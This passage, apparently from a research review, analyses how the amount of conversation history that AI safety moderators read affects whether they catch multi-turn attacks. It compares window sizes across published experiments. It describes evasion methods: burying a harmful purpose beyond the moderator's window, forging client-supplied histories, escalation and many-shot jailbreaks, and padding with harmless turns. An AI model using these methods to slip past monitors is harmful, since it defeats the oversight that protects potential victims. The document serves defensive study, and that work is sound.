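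If opponents know the window is fixed at *w* turns and use only harmful conversations with spans longer than *w*, coverage is zero, and the formula gives a recall of zero however sensitive the moderator is. The earlier average of 92% doesn't apply, because it came from conversations that these opponents no longer have. Albrethsen and colleagues also write that an attacker can defeat a window by spreading the attack over more turns than it holds. The attack must still work on the target model, which limits the spans an opponent can use.

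Even a small share of such attacks would reverse the result in the invented example. If attackers put the span outside the 10-turn window in a fraction *q* of harmful conversations, and the rest are unchanged, the window's recall becomes 0.77 × (1 − *q*). Assuming full history catches these attacks at the same rate as other harmful conversations, its recall stays at 0.75, and the window's recall falls below that once *q* reaches about 3%.

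That last condition may fail, because the same harmless text that pushes a purpose out of a window can cause dilution in a longer input. But with *q* at 10%, the 10-turn window's recall is about 0.70 and it catches none of the opponents' conversations, so full history beats it if the moderator catches only slightly more than a fifth of them.

Increasing *w* improves average coverage, but worst-case coverage remains zero as long as a conversation can have a span longer than *w*. A service could avoid this by limiting the length of conversations. For example, if it ended every conversation at turn 10, a 10-turn window would always contain the whole span, but users who wanted to continue would be cut off. Full-history scoring gives the same guarantee without that limit, but only while the entire conversation fits in the moderator's input. A detector that keeps the latest 24 turns still uses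 a window, even though most conversations in its benchmark would fit within it.

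## When early context can be buried

A span longer than the moderator's window is not enough for burying to work. Four conditions must hold together:

1. The target model still reads the early turns.
2. The moderator no longer reads them.
3. No earlier verdict stopped the conversation or left a carried score.
4. The later request looks harmless on its own.

In the former-partner conversation, a 5-turn window no longer includes turn 1 by the time the man asks about the school, so the second condition holds. The other conditions need more thought.

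The target model reads all fifteen turns, but turn 1 helps the man only if it changes the answer. If it doesn't, he has no reason to reveal his purpose, because he could ask about the school in a new conversation, where a moderator would have nothing to connect the question to. A deliberate attacker would therefore bury a purpose only when the target model can't give a useful answer without it. The man's question is general enough to answer without turn 1, so he looks more like someone who drifted back to the subject than someone with a plan.

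Turn 1 also gives the target model a reason to refuse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice when earlier signs of harmful intent change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases but only 16% in cases of harm to others, the category that includes the man's question. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it's unclear how often ChatGPT still misses the connection.

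The question about the school looks harmless alone, and better training on single prompts won't change that. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a moderator that checks the user's prompt before the target model answers. So that the moderator is trained not to react to keywords, its data pairs each kind of harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and in similar words, but with a different intent or framing. Across seven prompt benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. But the method relies on the intent being clear from the prompt itself. Without turn 1, the man's question is the harmless counterpart, and passing it is the right decision given the text the moderator has.

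Many multi-turn attacks don't meet this condition. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) describes attackers who reframe a conversation over several turns and then ask a directly harmful question. A recent-turn moderator can still catch that question, even if the earlier turns are outside its window.

### What happened to the earlier verdict

A moderator that runs at every turn scores the first turn before later turns can push it out of the window. In a live conversation, burying an early statement therefore works only if the moderator passed it at the time, or flagged it with no lasting effect.

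Turn 1 could easily pass, because the man hadn't asked for anything yet. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that scores each new user message, the conversation so far and the assistant's answers. They ran it against automated attacks of up to seven turns, each consisting of a user message and its answer. The defence caught only 18% of the attacks at the first turn with one target model and 29% with another. They attribute this to attackers designing the first turn to look benign.

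The opening turns did show some signs of risk, though. The defence answers normally when its risk score is 2 or less, answers with restrictions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. At the first turn, 86% of the attack conversations scored between 2 and 4, while fewer than 20% of the harmless questions in a separate test scored above 2. So a score too low to justify a refusal can still be worth carrying forward to later turns. However, the harmless questions were tested one at a time, and a long harmless conversation has many more chances to get a suspicious score.

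A flag on turn 1 also does little if the system blocks one answer and then carries on as before, as in AWS's sample code. The application may have to store the flag itself. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, when Claude refuses, the response includes the policy category behind the refusal. A developer could save that category as a flag, or show the user the refusal and keep no record of it.

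Once Ma and colleagues' defence refuses a turn, it refuses every later one without evaluating it. When they removed this rule, the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose from 1.59% to 5.15%, evidently because some attackers recovered from a refusal by trying something else. When they kept the rule but removed the part that analyses the conversation's history, 26.07% of attacks succeeded. A permanent refusal can't help until something triggers it, which might never happen in the former-partner conversation.

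The rule also penalizes people who trigger it by accident. On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process, the two target models refused 12.4% and 18.8% with this defence, up from 9.6% and 16.0% without it. Because the refusal is permanent, one mistake ends the whole conversation. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too conservative for a general-purpose assistant.

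### Histories that arrive in one piece

A moderator can have checked turn 1 earlier only if turn 1 passed through the system earlier. It may not have, because the services developers use to reach a target model often keep no record of the conversation. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as independent, so developers supply the previous messages with the new one. Anthropic's interface works the same way, and developers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's replies.

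Carrying earlier verdicts forward is safe enough when the developer's own server keeps the history. If the application accepts the list of messages from the user's device, the user can write both sides of a conversation that never took place. The former-partner conversation could then arrive as one request containing fifteen turns. A moderator with a 5-turn window would never have checked turn 1, so it would have no verdict on that turn to carry forward.

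Researchers who design moderators often assume that an attacker can't bury early context before a moderator has had a chance to check it. Sheta and colleagues and *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* both consider an attacker who controls the user's turns, and in the latter the target model or its surrounding software produces the assistant's turns. Such an attacker has to build up a conversation message by message, so a moderator can check each one.

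Client-supplied histories are common on small websites. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins found on more than 10,000 sites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, sent the message history from the visitor's browser without checking whether anyone had changed it. The number of exposed chatbots was probably below 8,000, because only 125 of 200 sites spot-checked from the full sample had a working chatbot. The makers of the most widely used plugin have since released fixes.

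Kaya and colleagues found that forged histories made attempts to misuse the chatbots three to eight times as effective. For example, they tried to get a shop's chatbot to write code, partly by forging messages from the site's owner. They didn't test whether a forged history gets harmful text past a moderator. The study shows that many sites accept forged histories, but it gives little evidence of how often anyone could use them to bury earlier context.

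The largest assistants are less exposed to this. Microsoft (2025) names Copilot and ChatGPT as systems that keep the conversation on their own servers. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025) recommends either storing the history that way or adding a cryptographic signature that reveals changes to it. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, tested checks of this general kind. The checks caught all 126 altered histories for each model tested and raised no false alarms.

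Such a check establishes that a history is genuine, but a genuine history can still be harmful. If the man really did write turn 1, the check will pass it. The operator then knows that turn 1 went through the system when it was new, so a moderator running at the time could have scored it. The operator still needs to have kept that score.

A moderator can also receive a genuine history all at once. If a user returns to a saved conversation after the company installs a new moderator, that moderator has never scored the early turns. Server storage may be brief, too. For example, Anthropic's server-kept threads, which are in beta, expire five minutes after the last request, so an application that allows longer breaks would need its own copy of the history to continue.

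A single long message can also bury context. If someone pastes in an old chat log or a long document with a question at the end, the message counts as one turn and fits inside any recent-turn window, but a token limit may still keep part of it from the moderator. *HaloGuard 1.0* handles long inputs in two stages. A fast check covers one window before the prompt goes to the target model, and a separate sliding scan covers the rest without delaying the answer. The scan may find the harmful passage only after the user has the answer, but the result can still affect the next turn if the system waits for it and acts on it.

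### The gap between the two views

Burying depends on the difference between what the target model reads and what the moderator reads. Suppose the moderator reads the last *w* turns and the target model reads the last *v*. If a conversation's span is *s*, the early text reaches the target model but not the moderator when

*w* < *s* ≤ *v*.

In the example, the span *s* is 15 turns and the moderator's window *w* is 5, so the early text is buried if the target model reads at least 15 turns. A 24-turn moderator would include turn 1, but if the target model reads 200 turns, early text can still be buried at any span from 25 to 200. With a 5-turn moderator, no text can be buried if the target model also reads only five turns.

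Some applications cut the target model's history that short. The sample application in Stream's developer tutorial *Implementing Context-Aware AI Responses in Your Chat App* sends only the last five messages to the target model. With that limit, the man's first message would have dropped out of both views by turn 15, and the target model would answer his question without knowing what he had said in it.

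That doesn't protect his former partner, though. A general answer about finding a child's school may be all he needs, and the target model can no longer see the text that gave it a reason to refuse. Shortening the target model's history stops the early text from making the answer more specific or useful to him, but it doesn't help when the harm comes from what the user will do with an ordinary answer. To catch that kind of harm, an operator has to let at least one of the two models read turn 1, or keep some record of it.

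Dropping old turns may not remove their influence either. When a conversation gets too long, an application can replace the early part with a summary. If the summary reduces turn 1 to "the user is looking for his daughter", the target model still has part of the context, but the moderator has it only if its input includes the summary. The summary may also omit that her mother was trying to get away from him, which made the question alarming.

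OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service that shortens a long conversation history and returns an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next request. A developer's text-based moderator can't read this item, which OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. The developer would have to check the original turns before the service compacts them, or keep a separate record of what they contained.

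Early turns can also influence later answers. If the assistant mentions the man's search for his daughter in turn 12, the target model can use that mention even after turn 1 is no longer in context. A moderator with a 5-turn window would see the mention too, unless it skips the assistant's messages, as Sheta and colleagues' detector does.

### Many-shot jailbreaking and gradual escalation

In burying, the harmless turns only take up space, and the target model could answer the final question just as well without them. Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, instead fills a long history with examples of compliance, which make the target model more likely to comply. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* treats many-shot jailbreaking as one of the threats that conversation-level detectors should address, and cites Ackerman and Panickssery's *Mitigating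 Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) as later work on defences.

The two attacks also differ in what a recent-turn moderator can see. Many-shot jailbreaking repeats its examples throughout the history, so the last few turns may contain some of them. The moderator can then see something suspicious, even if it underestimates how many examples came earlier. In a buried conversation, the last few turns can be entirely harmless.

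*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* describes conversations that begin on a benign topic and move toward harmful requests over 6 to 34 turns, with no clear point where they become harmful. Looking back at turn 1 of such a conversation may reveal nothing. The useful evidence is the direction of the conversation, and the latest requests are often the most suspicious, so a recent-turn window may catch the end of an escalation even though it misses the beginning. Ma and colleagues' defence first refused most attacks at the second turn and nearly all by the third, but they warn that attacks spread over much longer conversations would be harder to catch.

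Splitting a task into innocent-looking questions is closer to burying, since each question may pass on its own and the early ones can leave the window before the last one arrives. It differs from burying because the early turns contain no openly harmful purpose and the turns in between are part of the attack. Giovanny and colleagues found a related weakness in checks that examine one piece of text at a time. A false claim divided among several harmless-looking fragments passed every check.

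A detector can do well on one kind of attack without having been trained or tested on another. The 48,339 jailbreak conversations used to train the detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* fall into eight categories, and none is defined by a harmful purpose stated early and followed by harmless turns. One category, with 903 conversations, is nearly the reverse. It places a single harmful turn late in a harmless conversation, so a recent-turn window would contain the evidence. The paper's test set includes some attacks with harmless turns between their steps, but the overall recall of 92.1% is weak evidence of how well the detector catches attacks that bury early context.

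### What the attacker pays

Burying early context takes a longer conversation than asking directly, so the attacker spends more money or time. OpenAI charges developers for all the earlier text at every request, even when its server stores the conversation. For an attacker using a paid interface, total tokens therefore grow as steeply as they do for a full-history moderator. Someone using an ordinary chat application mainly spends time. A forged history avoids most of the waiting because all the turns arrive together, which is another reason for operators not to accept a history from the user's device.

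Attackers also usually lack information about the moderation system. Sheta and colleagues assume that an attacker may suspect there is a detector but doesn't know its threshold. An attacker may likewise suspect there is a window but not know its length. In that case, the attacker can't be sure that the early text has left the moderator's view. Adding more turns makes this more likely but worsens the attack's other drawbacks.

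One drawback for the attacker is that the target model may also lose track of the early context. After twelve turns of small talk, it may not connect the man's question with what he wrote at the beginning. It would then give the general answer he could have got if he had never mentioned his former partner. An attacker who needs the early text to shape the answer has then failed, even though nothing blocked the request.

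But a long conversation can also make the target model less careful. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in extended interactions. The 2026 training update was partly an attempt to fix this. Burying succeeds only if the target model remembers the purpose well enough to use it but doesn't treat it as a reason to refuse. How often that happens depends on the model, and measuring it requires experiments that add harmless turns.

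## Experiments that vary how much history the moderator reads

The most direct way to learn what a window misses is to run the same moderator on the same conversations with different amounts of history. Few researchers have done this for conversations with AI assistants, and their results conflict. Earlier experiments of this kind on online comments show that history can matter a great deal for a few messages and still barely change a classifier's average score.

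### Comment threads and grooming chats

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of crowdworkers to label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not. One group saw each comment alone. The other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these looked toxic only with context, and four looked toxic only without it.

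The effect is large relative to the number of toxic comments. The group with context labelled only 16 comments toxic, and the group without context had labelled more than half of those harmless. Some of the difference is probably chance, since each group gave only three judgments per comment and people disagree even when they read the same text. But workers with context also found more toxic comments in a larger sample, 151 in 10,000, compared with 59 in a different 10,000 for workers without it.

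Pavlopoulos and colleagues then gave several classifiers the previous comment and found no evidence that it helped. The ROC-AUC of Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, rose from 0.79 to 0.82, but the increase was not statistically significant. They suggest that context made no difference because so few comments depend on it. The shortage of toxic examples may be a better explanation. Each training set had only about 90 toxic comments from which to learn how context works, and each test set had only about 30 with which to detect a small improvement.

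In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on 10,000 comments from another collection. The previous comment changed 5.3% of the labels, almost the same share as before, but this time it more often made a comment look less toxic. For example, "Keep the hell out" seems hostile until one reads the previous comment, which asks for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Ten people judged each comment without context and five judged it with context, so differences between the workers may explain some of the changes.

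Xenos and colleagues found that giving Perspective the previous comment made no visible difference to its average error across all 10,000 comments. But it clearly reduced the error on comments where context had changed the share of people calling them toxic by at least 20 percentage points. A test on ordinary messages can therefore show no benefit from context even when context helps with the messages that need it.

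Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined tweets that workers had labelled twice, first alone and then with one to five earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of them. One of the researchers reviewed the changes and judged that context had been necessary in 55% of cases. The rest were mistakes or tweets that remained unclear with or without context. By that count, context was necessary for about 7% of all the tweets, which is close to the other two results.

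Most of the labels that changed (81%) went from toxic to harmless. More history can therefore help a moderator avoid false alarms as well as detect harm. A test that counts only the attacks a moderator catches would not measure the reduction in false alarms.

In grooming, an adult builds trust with a child over many messages, so researchers have long worked with stretches of chat. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) describes methods that classify segments of a chat or the whole chat, mostly after the chat has ended. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of research on grooming, lists a detector that combines a sliding window with a model of trust.

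Studies of early detection try to find how few messages from the start of a chat are enough to raise an alarm, while a test of a recent-turn window has to find how few messages from the end are enough. The available labels have also been a problem. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* points out that Vogt and colleagues (2021) had one label for each chat, which doesn't show which messages were dangerous. Without that information, researchers can't work out how much of the chat the harm spans.

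### A detector that does best with one message

Sheta and colleagues ran the most detailed test of window length on conversations with AI assistants. Their detector uses GradSafe, an existing method for single prompts, which looks for signs of harm inside the target model. It works in three steps:

1. It adds the reply "Sure" to the text in the window, as if the target model had agreed to help.
2. It calculates the gradient for that reply, a list of numbers that shows how small changes to the model's parameters would make the reply more or less likely. It keeps only the parameters that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
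3. It compares this gradient with the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts.

The score for a text *x* is the cosine similarity between the two:

*S*(*x*) = cos(*g*(*x*), *g*<sub>harm</sub>),

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient for the text and *g*<sub>harm</sub> is the average for the harmful prompts. A score of 1 means that the two point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they are unrelated. The target model doesn't have to write anything, but the operator needs access to its parameters, so this method can't protect a model that the operator only reaches through another company's interface.

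The researchers used this score in their sliding scanner, with windows of one to seven user messages, or up to thirteen turns counting the replies between them. For full history, they joined all the user messages and scored them once.

They tested this on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, which they chose to match the attacks in length. They also tested a second target model and a second kind of attack, called Crescendo. In Crescendo, a language model plays the attacker, starting with innocent questions and moving step by step toward a harmful goal. These are the ROC-AUC results:

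| User messages in the window | Human-written attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human-written attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| 4 | 0.757 | 0.565 | not reported |
| 5 | 0.750 | 0.563 | not reported |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| All, scored once | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

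On the human-written attacks with Llama, scoring one message at a time works best. Its lead over scoring three messages is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.064). Performance declines more slowly beyond three messages, and seven messages do about as well as the full history. At a 10% false-positive rate on the WildChat conversations, scoring one message at a time catches 51% of the attacks, while scoring the full history catches 32%.

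Even in conversations with at least seven user messages, the moderator does better when it reads one message (ROC-AUC 0.862) than when it reads the full history (0.741). Reading one message also works best for each of the six attack tactics with enough examples to compare, including the tactic of hiding the attacker's intention.

These results don't show that a moderator can safely read only the latest message. The one-message scanner still slides over the whole conversation and uses the highest score, so an openly harmful message counts however many harmless ones follow it. The researchers could compare it with a latest-message moderator by using the last of their existing scores instead of the highest, which would take almost no extra computing.

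The scan also has more chances to flag a conversation than full-history scoring does. In a conversation with six user messages, the one-message scan produces six scores and keeps the highest, while full-history scoring produces one. This difference probably doesn't explain much of the gap. In a conversation of up to seven user messages, the seven-message scan covers the whole history so far at each step, so it is equivalent to repeating full-history scoring at every message. Most of the conversations were probably this short, and the seven-message scan did no better than scoring everything once.

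Sheta and colleagues think the cause is dilution. Joining harmless messages to a harmful one changes the gradient and pulls it away from the harmful reference. If the harmless messages only added noise, subtracting their effect should help, but it lowered the ROC-AUC of the three-message scan from 0.761 to between 0.667 and 0.717, depending on the method. Dilution is still a reasonable explanation for the pattern on Llama, but the harmless messages don't just add noise that can be subtracted.

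The WildChat conversations aren't all harmless either. The researchers found jailbreak templates and attempts to test the model's limits, and kept them because real traffic includes both. Some of the "false positives" are therefore alarms an operator might want, so the detector looks somewhat worse than it is. It's unclear whether this affects some window lengths more than others.

#### Qwen and Crescendo

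On Qwen, scoring the full history gives the highest ROC-AUC and scanning one message gives one of the lowest, but all the scores are close to 0.5, so the detector barely works on this model with any window. But at a 10% false-positive rate, the one-message scan catches more of the attacks, 14.5% compared with 9.7% for full-history scoring, which does about as well as random guessing. The Llama result therefore doesn't carry over to Qwen, but the Qwen test gives an operator little reason to prefer full history.

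The detector does worse on Crescendo attacks. When it reads one message, it does no better than chance, and when it reads three, a random attack scores above a random harmless conversation only about 30% of the time. Flipping the scores wouldn't fix this, because the detector would rank the human-written attacks below harmless conversations.

This seems to happen because the harmful material in the successful Crescendo attacks is in the target model's answers, which the detector never reads. The user's messages are polite, formal questions about history, fiction or policy. Many real users write about more upsetting things less carefully, so their messages can score higher than the attacker's. Choosing another window can't make up for leaving out the model's answers. Llama Guard 3, given the same user messages, had a ROC-AUC of 0.139 with one message and 0.194 with all of them. It normally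 reads the assistant's replies too, so this isn't a fair measure of how well it works in general.

### A detector that does better with the full history

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, found that giving their detector more history helped. The detector starts with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. They trained the encoder to place harmful texts closer together and farther from harmless ones. They then divided each kind into clusters and kept the centre of every cluster as a prototype.

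To judge a new text, the detector measures its distance *d*<sub>h</sub> to the nearest harmful prototype and *d*<sub>b</sub> to the nearest harmless one. The harm score is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>(*d*<sub>h</sub> − *d*<sub>b</sub>)/*T*</sup>),

where *T* is a setting that controls how sharply the score reacts to the difference. A text halfway between the two prototypes scores 0.5, and the score rises as the text gets closer to the harmful one.

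The multi-turn test used 896 conversations, of which 568 were attacks. The attackers replaced words according to a cipher and spread their instructions over several user messages. Of the harmless conversations, 168 were ordinary and 160 used harmful or toxic words for a harmless goal. At each user message, the detector scored either that message alone or all the user messages so far. A conversation counted as flagged if the detector flagged any of these inputs.

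| Text scored at each step | Attacks missed | All harmless conversations flagged | Ordinary ones flagged | Ones with harmful words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest user message | 6.3% | 51.2% | 28.6% | 75.0% |
| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% | 0% | 45.0% |

With the full user history, the detector caught 12 more attack conversations and wrongly flagged 96 fewer harmless ones. Most of the benefit was in clearing harmless conversations, as it was with the tweets. A word that looks dangerous in one message may look innocent once the detector has read what the user is trying to do. Even so, the detector wrongly flagged almost half of the harmless conversations that contained harmful words, which would be far too many for a public chatbot.

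The comparison favours full history in one respect. Qiu and Li used the same threshold for both settings and chose it using complete prompts, each containing the whole request. A conversation's joined user messages resemble a complete prompt more than a single message does. With a separate threshold for single messages, the detector might have raised fewer false alarms, but it would then have missed more attacks.

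The improvement in missed attacks is also less consistent than the table suggests. The researchers tested versions of the encoder from six stages of training. The first flagged every conversation in both settings. With full history, the other five all raised fewer false alarms, but only three missed fewer attacks. In one of the remaining two, the share of missed attacks rose from 1.4% to 4.2%. The results in the table come from the last stage, where full history reached its highest accuracy.

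They also tested an ordinary classifier on top of the same encoder. At the last stage, the classifier flagged all 896 conversations with either input, so that stage reveals nothing about the effect of history. The comparison was useful at only one stage, where full history cut the classifier's false-positive rate from 80.5% to 30.5% and raised the share of attacks it missed from 0% to 1.9%. The results from both methods suggest that history mainly reduces false alarms on this dataset, but they are hardly independent because the methods share an encoder and a test set.

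### Windows for monitoring agents

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, such as editing a file or running a command, and a moderator can check each step before it happens. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) varied how many earlier steps the moderator read. The moderator, GPT-4.1-mini, checked 1,278 model-written records of coding tasks, each 3 to 20 steps long. In half of them, the agent did something harmful, such as copying private data or giving itself extra permissions.

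Recall was 0.58 when the moderator read only the current step, 0.60 when it also read three earlier steps, 0.62 with five, and 0.60 with all earlier steps. Time per check rose from 510 milliseconds with only the current step to 710 with five earlier steps and 850 with all of them. The researchers conclude that five earlier steps are best and that irrelevant early steps dilute the rest.

The recall figures support that only weakly. A difference of two percentage points is about 13 of the 639 harmful records, and Felicia and colleagues don't give the false-positive rate for each window, which is needed for a fair comparison. Their timing results support it somewhat better. Of the harmful records the moderator flagged, it caught 59% at the harmful step or within the next three steps when it read five earlier steps, compared with 55% when it read all earlier steps.

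The choice of test data affected the results far more than the window did. On a separate set of 216 records, the same kind of moderator had a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, compared with 0.62 and 36.4% on the set used to compare windows. The times are also approximate, since the paper reports 320 milliseconds in another test of what appears to be the same five-step setup.

The window's small effect here is also unsurprising. Each harmful record contains a step where the agent first does something it shouldn't, such as opening a backdoor into a system. A moderator can often recognise that action from the step alone, so this test is closer to catching an openly harmful message than to connecting two harmless-looking ones.

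### Why the results disagree

Sheta and colleagues, like Qiu and Li, compared scoring each user message separately with scoring all the user messages together. Both studies left out the assistant's replies. But one detector did best with single messages and the other with the full user history.

The type of attack probably explains much of this. A person writing a jailbreak often includes at least one message that looks suspicious on its own, which a scanner reading one message at a time can catch. An attacker using a cipher can explain the code in one message and write the request in another, so the detector needs both to identify what the user wants. In the Crescendo results, changing only the attack lowered the one-message ROC-AUC from 0.810 to 0.502, with the same detector, target model and harmless conversations.

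The detectors were also built from different kinds of text, and each may work best on input that resembles that text. GradSafe, which did best on single messages, compares each input with the average for single harmful prompts. Qiu and Li's detector did best on joined messages and had learned from complete requests. When Sheta and colleagues built their harmful reference from multi-turn conversations instead, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.751. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the test had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations.

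The best window for the gradient detector changed when Qwen replaced Llama as the target model, because the detector's scores come from inside that model. The prototype detector uses only the text, so its scores would be the same for any target model. An operator who replaces the target model would therefore have to choose the window again only if they use the gradient detector.

The studies also used different harmless conversations, and this choice can change results more than the window does. When Sheta and colleagues replaced real WildChat conversations with 183 harmless ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ROC-AUC of the three-message scan rose from 0.76 to 0.98. Those conversations were mostly two messages long and covered topics such as cooking and travel. Full-history scoring also rose to 0.98, so someone testing only on these conversations would have concluded that the window hardly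 matters. Qiu and Li took their harmless conversations from the same collection as the attacks. With full history, their detector raised no false alarms on the 168 ordinary conversations, but it might do much worse on real users' chats.

These differences make it hard to recommend one window for every moderator. Qiu and Li's results are better evidence for cases where the meaning is spread over several messages, and Sheta and colleagues' results are better evidence for cases where one message is enough to expose the user. Neither study used a large language model that read both sides of the conversation, the kind of moderator most likely to connect a question about a school with something the user wrote fourteen turns earlier.

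### Conversations too short for the window

A test can reveal what a window misses only if some of the evidence lies outside it. Many of the available conversations are too short for that:

| Conversations | Typical length | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Sheta and colleagues | median of 3 user messages | 7 user messages |
| Agent records, Felicia and colleagues | average of about 13 steps | 20 steps |
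| Multi-turn jailbreaks, Albrethsen and colleagues | median of 7 turns | 49 turns |
| Benchmark in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* | median of 8 turns | 102 turns |

The successful Crescendo attacks averaged 3.13 user messages, or about five turns counting the replies between them. A window of ten user messages would contain all of these attacks in full. If the ten turns include messages from both sides, the window would cut off the beginning of only those attacks with six or seven user messages. These attacks therefore can't show what a ten-turn window misses, and neither can the five-turn harmless dialogues in OpenAI's benchmark.

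Crescendo attacks can be longer than these. The researchers allowed up to 10 turns, but each attack ended once it succeeded, and attacks on Llama 3.1 8B usually succeeded quickly. Attacks on a more resistant model would probably have been longer. The software also failed in 51 of the 200 attempts because the text for the attacking model exceeded its limit of 8,192 tokens. The other 149 all succeeded. The failed attempts were probably among the longest, so removing them would have left a sample of unusually short attacks.

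The human-written attacks are better for this purpose. The researchers matched the WildChat conversations to them in length, and 580 of the 2,000 conversations fell into the longest group, so roughly 29% of the attacks were probably also long. When the moderator judges the seventh user message, the conversation has thirteen turns, and a ten-turn window leaves out the first three. But these attacks are a weak test of burying if the suspicious message comes near the end, and the high score for one-message windows suggests that a single message is often enough to reveal the attack, wherever it appears.

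Testers need to know where the evidence is in a conversation as well as how long the conversation is. Even the 102-turn conversation in the benchmark from *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* wouldn't test a ten-turn window if all its evidence were in the last ten turns.

Someone could find this out by removing early messages and checking what changes. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) does this for attacks, keeping the attacker's later messages unchanged and measuring how much of the earlier history they still need. This tests whether an attack can work without the early text, but a moderator may need that text even when the attack doesn't, as in the former-partner conversation.

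People would still have to label the span for a moderator by hand. Researchers who study online grooming have started to collect similar labels. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* labels each message by the strategy behind it, so that a detector can learn which messages signal risk. If conversations with AI assistants had similar labels, a tester could pick out the attacks whose span is longer than a given window.

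## Experiments that add harmless turns

In the former-partner conversation, the assistant replies to the man's statement, and twelve turns of small talk follow before he asks his question. Padding like this can affect the outcome in three ways:

- The statement leaves the moderator's view, as it does with a 5-turn window.
- The statement stays in view, but the moderator misses it or doesn't connect it with the question. This is dilution.
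- The target model stops acting on the statement. The attack fails if the statement no longer shapes the answer, but gets easier if the statement only stops being a reason to refuse.

An experiment that counts only successful attacks does not separate the effect of harmless turns on the moderator from their effect on the target model. A rise in successful attacks could come from either, and a flat result could mean that the two effects cancelled out. Operators need to know which effect occurred, because a longer window helps only when the relevant statement has left the moderator's view.

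### Padding a defence that reads the whole history

In *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) added harmless requests to attacks on AI agents that split a harmful task over several requests. In one example, the user has the agent write one function that returns a deletion command and another that returns the name of the top-level folder, then asks it to run the two together. The last request names neither the command nor the folder, so its meaning depends on the earlier turns.

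Their defence, ReDiR, is built into the agent and doesn't produce a separate verdict. Before each action, the agent's model processes the entire history with a small trained add-on switched on, and condenses it into eight vectors (lists of numbers). These are added to the agent's input and steer the agent toward ending the task if the history points to harm. On 295 tasks with tools that ReDiR hadn't been trained on, it reduced the share of successful attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, from 59.0% to 6.1%.

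The history has to fit into eight vectors however long it gets, so harmless material could crowd out the evidence of harm. To test this, the researchers inserted up to eight harmless requests just before the final harmful one. Each request also led to a tool call and a result, so it added several messages to the history. They used 30 tasks, ten for each of three kinds of tool. These are the numbers of attacks that succeeded:

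| Harmless requests added | File tasks | Terminal tasks | Database tasks | All 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 (6.7%) |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (10.0%) |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (6.7%) |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 (10.0%) |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 (6.7%) |

Dai and colleagues conclude that padding causes no systematic loss of safety. The overall attack success rate stays between 6.7% and 10.0%, a difference of one task out of 30. With two successes in 30, the true rate could be from about 1% to 22% (95% confidence interval), so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. In another test that appears to use the same settings, none of 30 attacks succeeded. If the tasks were the same, repeating the test without padding changed the result more than adding padding did.

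Although the total stayed flat, successes on the file tasks rose from none to two or three out of ten, while the other two groups fell from one to none. Three changes out of ten could easily be chance. The four padded runs don't confirm one another much, because they share the same tasks and each longer run includes the requests from the shorter ones. Still, a larger test on file tasks would be worthwhile.

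ReDiR reads the whole conversation, so the test can't show what a recent-turn window would miss. It comes closer to isolating dilution, but some of the evidence still comes after the padding. The harmful request is always last, and in some tasks it may look suspicious even without the earlier turns. In another example from the paper, a later request asks the agent to delete folders that it listed earlier.

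The researchers also didn't report how the agent behaves with padding but without ReDiR. Padding might have made the agent lose track of the earlier pieces, causing some attacks to fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. This was probably rare, because the agent deliberately ended the task in 26 or 27 of the 30 cases at every level of padding, and at most two attacks failed in any other way. Dilution therefore seems to have little effect on this defence with this amount of padding, though the small sample makes that conclusion quite uncertain.

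### Widening the moderator's window

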